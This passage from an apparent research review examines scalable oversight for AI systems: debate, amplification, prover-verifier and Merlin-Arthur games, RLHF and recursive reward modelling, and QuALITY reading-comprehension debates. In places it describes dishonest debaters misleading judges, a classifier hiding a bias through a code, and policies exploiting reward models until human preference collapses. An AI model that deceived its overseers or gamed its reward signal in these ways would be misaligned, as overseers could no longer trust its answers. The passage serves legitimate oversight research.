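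Irving and colleagues note another way the comparison with Go could mislead. A losing Go player has good reason to start a large, risky fight, because only winning counts and the fight improves the chance of winning, even though it lowers the expected score. This is harmless in Go, but a losing debater might gamble in the same way by lying. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could award points on a scale instead of declaring a winner, so that a gamble that is bad on average would lower the debater's expected reward. The judge would then have the harder task of deciding how much better one side did.

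### Amplification on five puzzles

Christiano and colleagues did train a model. They tested iterated amplification on five kinds of puzzle, each with a set of facts and questions about them. In one, the facts amount to 64 numbered boxes, each containing the number of the box to visit next, and the question is where someone ends up after, say, 40 steps from box 5. The others were to

- work out the value of a variable in a chain of 64 definitions,
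- add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern,
- find the length of the shortest route between two points in a network,
- find the label of the group to which a point belongs.

A hand-written program took the place of the person, H. To find where 40 steps from box 5 lead, the program queries a copy of the model, X, for the box reached after 20 steps, then for the box reached after 20 more. Once X has learned to answer questions about 20 steps, it can learn the answers that H and the copies of X produce together for 40. H looks up the number in any single box directly, and the result is always correct.

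Some of the puzzles don't divide into simpler questions as neatly. To find the first step of a shortest route, H asks X for a suggestion, then gets a second candidate by asking again or by picking a random neighbouring point. H checks that both candidates are neighbours and has X judge which is closer to the destination. This improves only a little on X's own guess, but that is enough for amplification to work.

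X was a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It started from random weights and worked with a vocabulary of 10 to 30 symbols, so the experiment involved no language or pretraining. Because X's architecture was much the same as a language model's, the experiment is better evidence about training from scratch than about a change of architecture.

Ordinary supervised learning, in which the same kind of model sees the correct answer to every training question, took tens of millions of labelled answers. With amplification, X learned all five tasks from 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task, and needed only modestly more training steps. Each question took about twice as much computation, because the team had to produce an answer before X could learn from it. X was always a little less accurate than the team it was copying,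 and the team depended on several of X's answers being right, but the errors did not stop X from learning the longer problems.

The saving was possible because the stand-in for H had to learn only a short, fixed recipe. Christiano and colleagues expect that learning to split tasks will generally be easier than learning to solve them. But they also expect realistic tasks to need many more examples, which is why they say that imitating the person might take "a high-quality language model". A person splitting up the transit question uses a lot of knowledge about cities and what people want from a bus. Without pretraining, the stand-in would have to learn all of this from records of H at work.

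Christiano and colleagues say that their results don't show whether people can break interesting real tasks into parts. They also list the condition that the training questions must cover every subquestion H might ask, as well as the questions people care about. This was simple for the puzzles, because half of a 40-step problem is a 20-step problem. But subquestions about a transit system could be about almost anything, and someone would have to make sure that X had been trained on them.

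### Letting the judge learn as well

In both 2018 experiments, the judge or the person followed fixed rules. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trained the judge at the same time as the system it was checking. In the game, a strong system called the prover earns reward whenever a limited system called the verifier answers yes, and the verifier earns reward for answering correctly.

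In one task, each image was a 10 by 10 grid of red and blue pixels containing a plus sign, and the verifier had to detect whether the plus was blue. The verifier could look at only a small part of the image, while the prover saw all of it and could send the verifier a few numbers. The numbers had no preset meaning. During training, the prover learned to send the position of the blue plus, and the verifier learned to look there. If there was no blue plus, the prover sent the position of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier looked there and answered no.

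High accuracy during training could be misleading, because the verifier might have learned to recognise some accidental sign that the prover was bluffing. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways, by training the prover further and by searching directly for the numbers most likely to fool it. Its reported precision, which falls when it accepts false claims, was 1.0 against the first attack and 0.99 against the second. Another verifier, trained with a prover whose goal was always to help it reach the right answer, scored 0.0 against both. The two verifiers used the same kind of networks, and the difference came from training the first against a prover that could score better by misleading it.

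Anil and colleagues also proved that it matters who commits to a strategy first. If the verifier commits to a way of checking before it sees the question, and the prover then adapts to it, every equilibrium is a reliable procedure. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages, since anything informative would also help the verifier recognise false claims. If both choose at once, the game has reliable equilibria but also useless ones, such as a verifier that ignores all messages. These results favour judges who fix their standards in advance, and they should also hold for a successor to language models because they depend on the players' incentives, not on the kind of network.

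The main limitation for oversight is that the verifier learned from the correct label of every training image. Irving and colleagues avoided this kind of help by freezing their judge. The transit plan has no such labels, so a verifier would have to learn to check on questions with known answers and then apply that skill to the plan. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) later adapted the game to make language models' written solutions easier to check.

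### Correct verdicts from meaningless evidence

Two networks that invent their own way of communicating can reach the right answer in a way no person would accept. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, give the example of telling photographs of boats from photographs of islands. One network sees the whole photograph and chooses a piece of it, and the other has to name the subject from that piece. Both kinds of photograph contain sea and sky, so the networks can settle on a code in which sea means "boat" and sky means "island". Their accuracy is then perfect, although neither piece is evidence for either answer.

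They fix this by adding an adversary, Morgana. Arthur, the judge, receives a piece of the input either from Merlin, who wants him to answer correctly, or from Morgana, who wants him to answer incorrectly. He doesn't know who sent it, and he may answer "don't know". Morgana can exploit the code by sending the sky from a photograph of a boat. Arthur then has to stop relying on sea and sky, so Merlin has to find a feature that really distinguishes the two classes.

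Wäldchen and colleagues tried this on census records. They set up a hiring classifier that was meant to accept only men, and penalised Merlin for revealing a person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin hid the bias behind a code, showing Arthur the person's education for a man and the working hours for a woman. When Arthur also had to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, a moderate penalty no longer stopped Merlin from revealing the person's sex. A stronger penalty did stop him, but Arthur's accuracy then fell to 45%, close to guessing. So the classifier could not discriminate and hide it at the same time. This worked only because the researchers had removed marital status and family relationship from the records. Both are so closely tied to sex that Merlin could have used them instead, and Morgana could not have exposed him.

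They also derived a guarantee that doesn't require anyone to play perfectly. Let *c* be the rate at which Merlin fails to convince Arthur of the right answer and *s* the rate at which Morgana fools him, taking the worse of the two classes in each case. If both classes are equally common, the evidence Merlin sends points to the right class with an average probability of at least

1 − *c* − *rs* / (1 − *c* + *rs*).

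The factor *r* is a measure of how unevenly the data are arranged, divided by Morgana's success at finding persuasive features relative to Merlin's. The unevenness measure is large if features that are spread thinly over many examples of one class are concentrated in a few examples of the other. If *c* and *s* are both 5% and *r* is 1, the guarantee is 90%. If Morgana is only half as good as Merlin, *r* doubles and the guarantee drops to 85%. With an *r* of 6, it is 71%. This quantifies the requirement that opponents be evenly matched, and it applies to any kind of player. However, Wäldchen and colleagues have no way to confirm that the unevenness measure is small for a given set of data.

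They argue that debate would not give the same assurance without further assumptions, and give a constructed example. Each item is a pair of neighbouring whole numbers, and its class depends on whether the smaller number is odd. The number 3 could belong to the pair 2 and 3 or to the pair 3 and 4, so it is no evidence for either class. But Merlin and Arthur can have a convention that Merlin always reveals the smaller number. In a debate, Arthur sees what both Merlin and Morgana reveal. If Morgana reveals the larger number, he knows the whole pair, and if she repeats Merlin's number, he can rely on the convention. He therefore classifies every pair correctly, even though neither number alone is evidence for the class.

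This would matter if people had to rely on the arguments, or if a learned judge were standing in for a human who didn't know the convention, but not if someone only wanted correct verdicts. The digit experiment avoided the problem because its judge had stopped learning before the debates began.

Kori, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, used debate for a different purpose, to explain an image classifier's answers. Two agents argue for and against an answer, using features from inside the classifier as their arguments. The agents may disagree about what a feature supports. The resulting explanations were more faithful to the classifier than those from conventional methods. But an explanation can be faithful even when the classifier's answer is wrong, so the experiment shows that agents can argue using a network's internal features, not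 that such arguments lead a judge to the truth.

### Debate and direct questioning on the same task

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained debaters from scratch on a task without language and compared debate with other protocols. The task was to decide whether two graphs, each with about ten points joined by lines, have the same structure. The agents were neural networks designed for graphs, and they learned by trial and error from rewards. Hammond and Adam-Day limited the verifier so that it couldn't solve every case alone.

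In the most successful protocol, the verifier could question a single prover over several rounds. It could, for example, pick a point in one graph and ask for the matching point in the other. If the prover can supply one, the graphs are probably the same. Verifiers trained with this protocol became almost perfect at recognising valid cases. Debate, the one-message game of Anil and colleagues, and a version with two provers on the same side brought no improvement.

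Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task. A verifier that can't send messages can't ask for a matching point, and learning to ask for one is harder when more than one prover is answering. The result is therefore weak evidence against debate in general. But in complexity theory, debate and questioning a single prover are equally powerful, as both reach PSPACE. The theory gave no reason to expect that these networks would learn one and not the other, and it may be no better a guide to what a successor system would learn.

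The smallest verifiers failed even with a trained prover. The prover helped most when the verifier couldn't do the task alone but could learn to use the prover's answers. This fits the expectation that a judge needs some minimum competence before any of these protocols is useful.

In a second experiment, Hammond and Adam-Day had language models check computer programs for bugs, and every protocol, including debate, did modestly better than a verifier trained alone. Pretraining may be the reason, but comparing the two experiments can't establish that, because they also used different tasks and training methods, and a small change to the training procedure made the lone verifier in the second experiment much more accurate.

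## How learning from human feedback moved from game agents to language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns from people's judgments of its behaviour. Researchers first used this oversight method at scale on simulated robots and video games, and it later became a common way to train language models. It is simpler than debate or amplification because people judge the behaviour without help, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls it an important building block of both, and of recursive reward modelling. If RLHF had not carried over to language models, all three would have looked much less promising.

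### Comparing clips of robots and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents for tasks such as scrambling an egg, whose reward is hard to write down. People can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but an agent may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. The team therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would judge the agent's behaviour. They trained the agent, collected human judgements and trained the reward model at the same time.

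1. The agent acted in a game or simulation and learned to earn high scores from the reward model.
2. A person watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip, declared a tie or said that they couldn't tell.
3. The reward model learned to predict these choices.

The reward model gives every moment of a clip a score, *r*, based on what the agent observed and did. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total scores of two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

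P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

The predicted chance that a person prefers one clip depends only on the difference between the two totals. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess turn a gap in points into a chance of winning in the same way. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. People sometimes pick the wrong clip even when the better one is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a tenth of the answers were random.

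They tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, with 700 comparisons each, and seven Atari games, with 5,500 each. A comparison took three to five seconds, so each task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. Each task has a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure results. On the robot tasks, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward.

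The Atari results were mixed. In Enduro, a driving game, human feedback worked better than the game's own score, because the agent rarely overtook another car by chance and people gave it credit for getting closer to the car in front. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

The method also taught behaviours that had no ready-made reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. It started from random weights, was not trained on any human writing and could only move its joints. The people comparing clips didn't need to know how the agent worked. For the standard tasks, the contractors received a short description of good and bad behaviour and were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen".

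People had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the rallies went on indefinitely. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added expert demonstrations to the comparisons, and their agents beat the best human scores they used as a reference in two of nine games. They also ran the test that Leike and colleagues cite, in which the reward model was frozen and the predicted score kept rising while the real game score collapsed.

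### From clips to text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. People read four possible continuations of a passage, or four summaries of an article, and picked the best. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and GPT-2 learned to write text that the reward model scored highly.

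Ziegler and colleagues made two main changes. They started both the reward model and the model under training from the pretrained GPT-2, since a network can't predict which summary people prefer unless it understands language. They also added a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The full reward for a text was

*R* = *r* − *β* log(*π* / *ρ*),

where *r* is the reward model's score, *π* is the probability that the model under training would write the text, *ρ* is the probability that the original would have written it, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. With *β* at 0.03, the value for summaries of Reddit posts, a text that had become 100 times as likely lost about 0.14 points, on a scale where the original model's scores had a standard deviation of 1.

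The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text for which the reward model's scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because people choosing the most cheerful continuation of a story were judging only its style. In a test without the penalty, a model trained to sound positive wrote gibberish.

For a given *β*, the best possible model under this reward is the original with each text's probability multiplied by exp(*r*/*β*) and then rescaled. A text that the original would never write still has zero probability, so the method can only select among texts that GPT-2 could already write, and it works only if some of them are good. The backflipping robot started from random movements, and there was no reason to keep it close to those.

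About 5,000 human comparisons were enough to change GPT-2's style. Training it to summarize took up to 60,000, and the resulting model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. People still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some of these people were checking for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy, which would have taught the model to copy.

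A bug in the same project showed that pretraining doesn't protect against a bad reward. The bug reversed the sign of the reward but kept the model's output close to natural language. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked more closely with the people comparing summaries and collected 64,832 comparisons. They used the 2017 formula for pairs, but gave each summary a single score instead of adding up scores for each moment. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. But collecting the data took thousands of hours of human work, while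 an Atari game had taken at most five.

The reward model still failed under strong optimization. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models with weaker and weaker drift penalties. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. The frozen reward models in Atari had failed in much the same way, so this weakness also carried over from game agents to language models.

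Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask of GPT-3, a language model whose largest version had 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. They preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. For the largest model, the additional training used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining.

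The trained models also followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about computer code, though over 96% of the training data was in English and little of it concerned code. In 2017, each new behaviour had needed its own comparisons, such as 800 to make a robot run on one leg and 1,300 to make a car in Enduro keep level with the traffic. The language models seem to have needed much less teaching per task because they had already learned a lot about the tasks in pretraining.

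| | Robots and games, 2017 | Language models, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What people judge | Two short clips | Two to nine texts |
| What learns from their choices | A reward model | A reward model |
| How the model improves | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
| Where the model starts | Random weights | A pretrained language model |
| Where the reward model starts | Random weights | A pretrained language model |
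| Penalty for drifting from the start | None | Yes |

### Recursive reward modelling on books and critiques

RLHF works only as long as people can tell which output is better. Recursive reward modelling is meant for cases where they can't, and it uses other models to help them evaluate. Leike and colleagues proposed it for agents in general, whose actions might be motor movements or keystrokes. Their examples of results that people can't evaluate alone include machine code, a folded protein and the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem.

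The proposal assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. The helpers' checks must also cover everything that matters, because the new agent may change any unchecked aspect of the result in arbitrary ways. Leike and colleagues suggest having one helper propose a list of checks and another look for omissions. They leave open whether the helpers' mistakes would grow from one agent to the next.

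Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a version of this on novels and other long books. A fixed program cut each book into short sections. GPT-3 learned from human examples and comparisons to summarise each section, then to summarise groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People judging the higher-level summaries read the model's earlier summaries instead of the book. Having someone read the entire book for each judgment would have cost over 50 times as much.

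The model could summarize whole books after training on only the first group of sections and the summary that combined them. About 5% of its book summaries were as good as human-written ones, but many left out important details. For example, its best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* starts with his election as president and omits his childhood and marriage. A person can trace a suspicious claim back to the page it came from, but omissions are harder to catch because someone who has only the lower summaries can't see what they left out.

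Wu and colleagues could also let a program divide the work, because every part of the job was a summary. Like the amplification puzzles, their experiment doesn't show how many real tasks people could divide.

*Recursive reward modelling also needs helpers that find faults.* In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), a model wrote critiques of answers for people to use. People who had the critiques found more flaws, including serious ones, in about the same time, and rated the answers lower. They edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques they used. However, the largest increase was in minor flaws, and the model had learned to write critiques from the same group of people. The experiment therefore shows that a helper can make people more careful at a task they already understand, but it is weaker evidence that a helper could show them flaws they could not recognise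 themselves.

### What this precedent can support

RLHF kept the same main loop when it moved from game agents to language models, which is some evidence that oversight methods don't depend on a model's internals. Developers can also replace the human judge with an AI without changing the loop. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were looking for methods that would also work for future AI systems.

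This is still only one case, and a method that had failed to transfer to language models would not have become well known. Christiano and Leike co-wrote both the 2017 and 2022 papers, so the method had people who knew it well and wanted it to succeed. The two paradigms also had a lot in common, since the game agents and the language models were both neural networks that learned from rewards by similar algorithms.

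Ziegler and colleagues chose to work with language partly because they thought debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling would require it, as "natural language is how humans communicate complex ideas". This meant RLHF was applied to models that produced output people could read and already had many human concepts. A successor that produced something other than text, or that learned only from its own experience, might lack both advantages. It might also have no sensible starting point for the drift penalty to keep it close to, and its developers would have to rely more on fresh human comparisons, as researchers did in 2017.

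The 2017 experiments show that agents with no language or human concepts can learn from human judgments, often from a few hours of feedback. But some of their behavior was easy to judge, since anyone can see whether a robot has landed on its feet. Even in Qbert, people may have struggled to tell which clip was better from two seconds of play, and most people could not judge a new protein from a clip.

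People would need helpers for those cases, but the trials with books and critiques tested helpers only on text. As with amplification, a language model could perhaps still be the helper for a different kind of system. But it would have to evaluate proteins or motor commands and explain their faults to a person, which is much harder than summarising a chapter.

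## Debates about texts the judge cannot read

The search programs in the digit experiment could only reveal pixels, but people and language models can argue in words. To test whether such arguments lead a judge to the truth, researchers needed questions that they knew the answers to but the judge could not answer alone. They usually gave the debaters a story that the judge could not read, and the judge had to answer a question about it using what the debaters wrote and quoted.

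### Why researchers hid the story

The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The question writers had read the whole text. Readers under time pressure could answer only about half of the questions, while overall human accuracy was 93.5%. For debates, researchers mostly use science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They keep two of the four answers, the right one and the wrong one that earlier readers found most tempting.

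One question is about a story in which an alien ship has captured some people. It asks what the ship cares about most. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both sides can quote the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The dishonest side adds that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The honest side replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge without the story can't check this, but can notice that the dishonest side never quotes a passage mentioning any.

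Hiding the story from the judge makes anyone who has read it an expert by comparison, so researchers could test debate before AI systems were better than people at anything relevant. The judge's general knowledge also helps little, because the stories are fiction.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, hid the text from the judge for another reason. They first tried debate without hidden texts, and it beat simpler methods on only one of ten sets of questions. Having a weaker model judge debates between copies of GPT-4 did not help either. They concluded that a judge that can see everything may ignore the debate and answer from its own knowledge. This is a sensible reason for hiding the text, but it also means they chose a set-up in which debate had already looked more promising.

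### Two studies in which arguments did not help

The first studies let judges see the story but limited their time with it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, recruited 194 online workers as judges and gave them 90 seconds per question. Depending on the condition, judges saw the story alone, the story with short excerpts that paid writers had chosen to support each answer, or the story with the excerpts and a written argument for each answer.

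The excerpts helped the judges, but adding arguments did not. On questions where the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, the judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. In a later survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading.

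The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in them. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Sixteen judges, picked for doing well in a pilot, had up to five minutes per decision. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts alone, 72.8% with arguments added, and 72.2% with counter-arguments as well. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the arguments still made no significant difference when bonuses encouraged unsure judges to abstain.

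Both studies compared judges who had only well-chosen excerpts with judges who also had arguments. The arguments had no measurable benefit.

### Human debaters against human consultants

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story completely from the judge and got a better result. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, acted as both debaters and judges. On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. Quotations appeared in yellow so the judge knew they were verbatim. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer every round and decided when to stop.

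The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a human consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time and could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater.

The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Raising *p* from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 points, so it is worth three more rounds but not four. This rewards judges for reporting what they really believe, and discourages them from asking for quotations until they have read most of the story.

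Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and they revealed less of the story (3.5% compared with 5.8%). Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A debater can't hide such evidence, because the opponent has the same story and a strong incentive to quote it.

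The difference in accuracy was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but Michael and colleagues did not fully control the data collection. They introduced consultancy several months after the debates began, and the participants changed over that time. The researchers used partial controls to check their results.

They also had GPT-4 argue before human judges, who were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less than the human debaters did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% if it defended the right one.

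Michael and colleagues suggest that debate worked better in their study than in Parrish and colleagues' because the judge could extend the debate, ask questions, and see none of the story beyond the quotations. But they also used a different comparison from Parrish and colleagues. Their result shows that two opposing experts are better than one unreliable expert, but because none of their judges decided from quotations alone, it doesn't show that the experts' arguments improve on their quotations.

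### Language models as debaters

Khan and colleagues used language models for all the debaters. In their main experiments, two copies of GPT-4 Turbo wrote their arguments at the same time, for three rounds. Each debater could write up to 150 words per round, and a consultant could write up to 300. Software searched the story for each quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked it as verified or unverified. The researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations.

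Twenty-one people made 953 judgments on 47 questions, and language models judged the same kinds of transcripts. The table compares these results with those of Michael and colleagues.

| Who argued | Who judged | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
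| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | A language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 60% score for people without help was measured on a separate set of questions. A model judge with the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between judging without help and judging with the story. Researchers call this share the performance gap recovered.

Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and extra rounds did not help them. These findings make it less likely that longer debates and questions from the judge explain why Michael and colleagues succeeded, though people may respond to longer debates differently from model judges.

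It is also unclear why debate beat consultancy here but not when Michael and colleagues used GPT-4. Khan and colleagues used a newer model and selected its most persuasive arguments, but debate also beat consultancy in their first trial, which used GPT-4 without selecting arguments.

### Why more persuasive debaters helped the judge

Khan and colleagues tested whether more persuasive debaters mislead a judge more often. To make debaters more persuasive without using the correct answers, they had a model write several versions of each argument, 16 in the main experiments. A second model, which like the judge had not seen the story, chose the version that seemed most likely to convince the judge.

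In one debate, a debater had to argue that the narrator did not see a man called Gorb as a hero. One version of the argument quoted the narrator saying that he drew the line at being cheated himself. The second model gave this version a 99.98% chance of winning against a token reply. It gave about 95% to another version, which said the narrator "wasn't buying it".

Khan and colleagues then held a tournament among 20 debaters, based on four language models with different amounts of selection. The debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall. When two copies of the same model debated, the judge was more accurate if that model had a higher rating.

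Both sides benefited from the selection, so it must have helped the honest side more. This is probably because the story usually contains better evidence for the right answer, so a debater who is good at finding and choosing quotations gains more when defending that answer. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations, and longer ones. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the honest debater used evidence poorly, for example by overlooking a passage that would have settled the question.

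In consultancy, the same kind of selection made judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, which leaves more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers. Consultancy also has no opponent to supply the passages that a dishonest consultant leaves out.

These results show that persuasion can help judges reach the right answer when both sides have the same evidence and most of it supports that answer. But choosing the best of 16 arguments optimises for persuasion much less strongly than training a model to win. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did train its debaters, and again found that judges became more accurate as the debaters improved.

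### A judge who cannot see the picture

In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) replaced the story with an image. Their debaters were four models that could process both images and text, and the judge was a model that could process only text. The questions ranged from simple yes-or-no questions about a picture to mathematics and college-level problems. The judge read each debater's description of the image and two rounds of arguments.

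Two models debated a question only if they had answered it differently, and each defended its own answer rather than an assigned one. The consultants also argued for their own answers, unlike those in the QuALITY experiments.

On the disputed questions, the weakest model had been right 30.7% of the time by itself, while the judge was right in 46.5% of that model's consultancies and 59.3% of its debates. A judge could have made some of this gain simply by siding with the opponents, who were often right when the weakest model was wrong. The strongest model is a better test. It had been right 55.0% of the time by itself, while the judge was right in 59.9% of its consultancies and 60.5% of its debates, so the opponent added very little.

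The judge was a reasoning model with about 32 billion parameters, while each debater had about 7 billion. The judge couldn't see the image, but it may have been better than the debaters at working out an answer from their descriptions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a less capable judge can supervise more capable debaters.

Adhikari and Lapata also used the judge's written reasons to train a model that had not taken part in the debates. Its average score on question sets left out of its training rose from 45.3% to 52.1%. Training on reasons from consultancies instead lowered the average to 43.4%. So the judge's reasons from debates could help train a model that worked with images, although that model answered in text.

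### Whether hidden information can stand in for superior ability

Khan and colleagues' debaters and judges differed only in what they could see, so a judge could have caught up by reading the story. A person judging a much more capable AI system might read everything the system had read and still not understand its reasoning. Khan and colleagues list this among their study's limitations.

Michael and colleagues argue that hiding the story from the judge is a reasonable way to model a debate between systems that know much more than the judge. This covers some realistic cases, such as debates between systems that have read far more scientific papers than any person could. They acknowledge that their results might not extend to larger gaps in knowledge, or to gaps in skill at reasoning and persuasion.

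The Google DeepMind plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describes the QuALITY judge as "artificially limited". It says the future gap between people and AI will probably include many things that hiding information from the judge does not reproduce. The main alternative is a weaker model as the judge, but the plan warns that such a judge may reason too poorly about the arguments to give a reliable training signal. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore creates the gap in several ways at once. It also reports an objection by Zachary Kenton and colleagues that verified quotations and privileged access to the text limit how far QuALITY experiments can test the advantages theory predicts for debate.

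The kind of gap between the debaters and the judge matters because some kinds make obfuscated arguments more likely. These are arguments containing an error that neither debater can locate. Barnes and Christiano found this problem in debates mostly about physics questions, but Michael and colleagues saw no significant sign of it in debates about stories hidden from the judge, probably because an honest debater can refute most false claims about a story by finding the right passage. A proof or a complicated plan may contain an error that neither debater can locate, and experiments with hidden stories provide little evidence of how a judge would respond to one.

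The QuALITY results are therefore decent evidence that debate can help people supervise a system that has more information than they do, but much weaker evidence that it can help them supervise one that reasons better than they do.

### What the results owe to language models

Khan and colleagues gave the debaters the rules, an assigned answer and the transcript so far. Without any training in debate, the models could defend a position, attack an opponent's claim and support a point with a quotation. They had probably learned much of this from human writing. An AI system not pretrained on human writing would have to learn to argue before anyone could run the same experiment on it.

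The training of these models may also have made debate look better. Khan and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback often concede when defending a wrong answer, which makes the judge's job easy. They chose QuALITY partly because its tempting wrong answers make such concessions less common. They say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models, and it is just as unclear for a successor that had never learned to prefer honest answers.

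Exact quotation was possible because the evidence was text. A simple program can check whether a quotation appears in a story. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, model judges became less accurate in both debate and consultancy, because the dishonest side could lie more easily.

The questions also suited quotation, since a few short passages could usually settle them. *L-Eval* (2023), which reused some of these stories to test language models, found that most QuALITY questions could be solved by extracting paragraphs. Michael and colleagues excluded questions that needed only a sentence or two of context, but their debates still revealed very little of each story. They point out that some knowledge, such as an expert's intuition or a complex pattern learned from many examples, may not have a short justification. For example, a system that has learned to identify good drugs from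 data on millions of molecules might have no short piece of evidence to support its choices.

Finally, the judges already understood what they were reading. A quotation about angry masters and captured passengers makes sense to someone who has never seen the rest of the story. The experiment therefore met the requirement that the model and the judge share concepts, but mostly because of the material chosen.

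### Evidence other than quotations

One could reply that debate needs evidence the debaters can't fake, but that this evidence doesn't have to be quotations. The pixels in the digit experiment met that condition without any language. Khan and colleagues expect mathematical debates to use simulators and physics debates to use experimental data. Michael and colleagues suggest running the code in debates about computer programs, and proposing new experiments to settle scientific disputes.

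The QuALITY studies give this reply some support. Khan and colleagues also tried debates in which the models could quote the story but not argue. Model judges were much more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, because free text helped the dishonest side. The human judges in the single-turn study also did best with excerpts alone. A successor system that could select good evidence but couldn't write might therefore still take part in a useful debate.

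A debater would need to take its evidence from a record that it couldn't change, such as the software's own copy of a QuALITY story. Even if developers could protect a robot's sensor log equally well, the judge would also have to understand an excerpt from it. Few people could interpret ten seconds of readings from a robot's joints the way most can interpret a sentence from a story.

A judge may need help interpreting evidence even when it is genuine. In the debate about the alien ship, both sides could quote the same sentence, and a quotation checker would have approved it for both. The judge needed someone to point out that bounty hunters never appear in the text. Kovařík and Carey's debaters couldn't make this kind of claim about a whole record. Judging by their model, revealing facts one at a time stops working when the answer depends on too many of them. Quotations alone may have done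 well on QuALITY because its answers rarely depended on that many facts.

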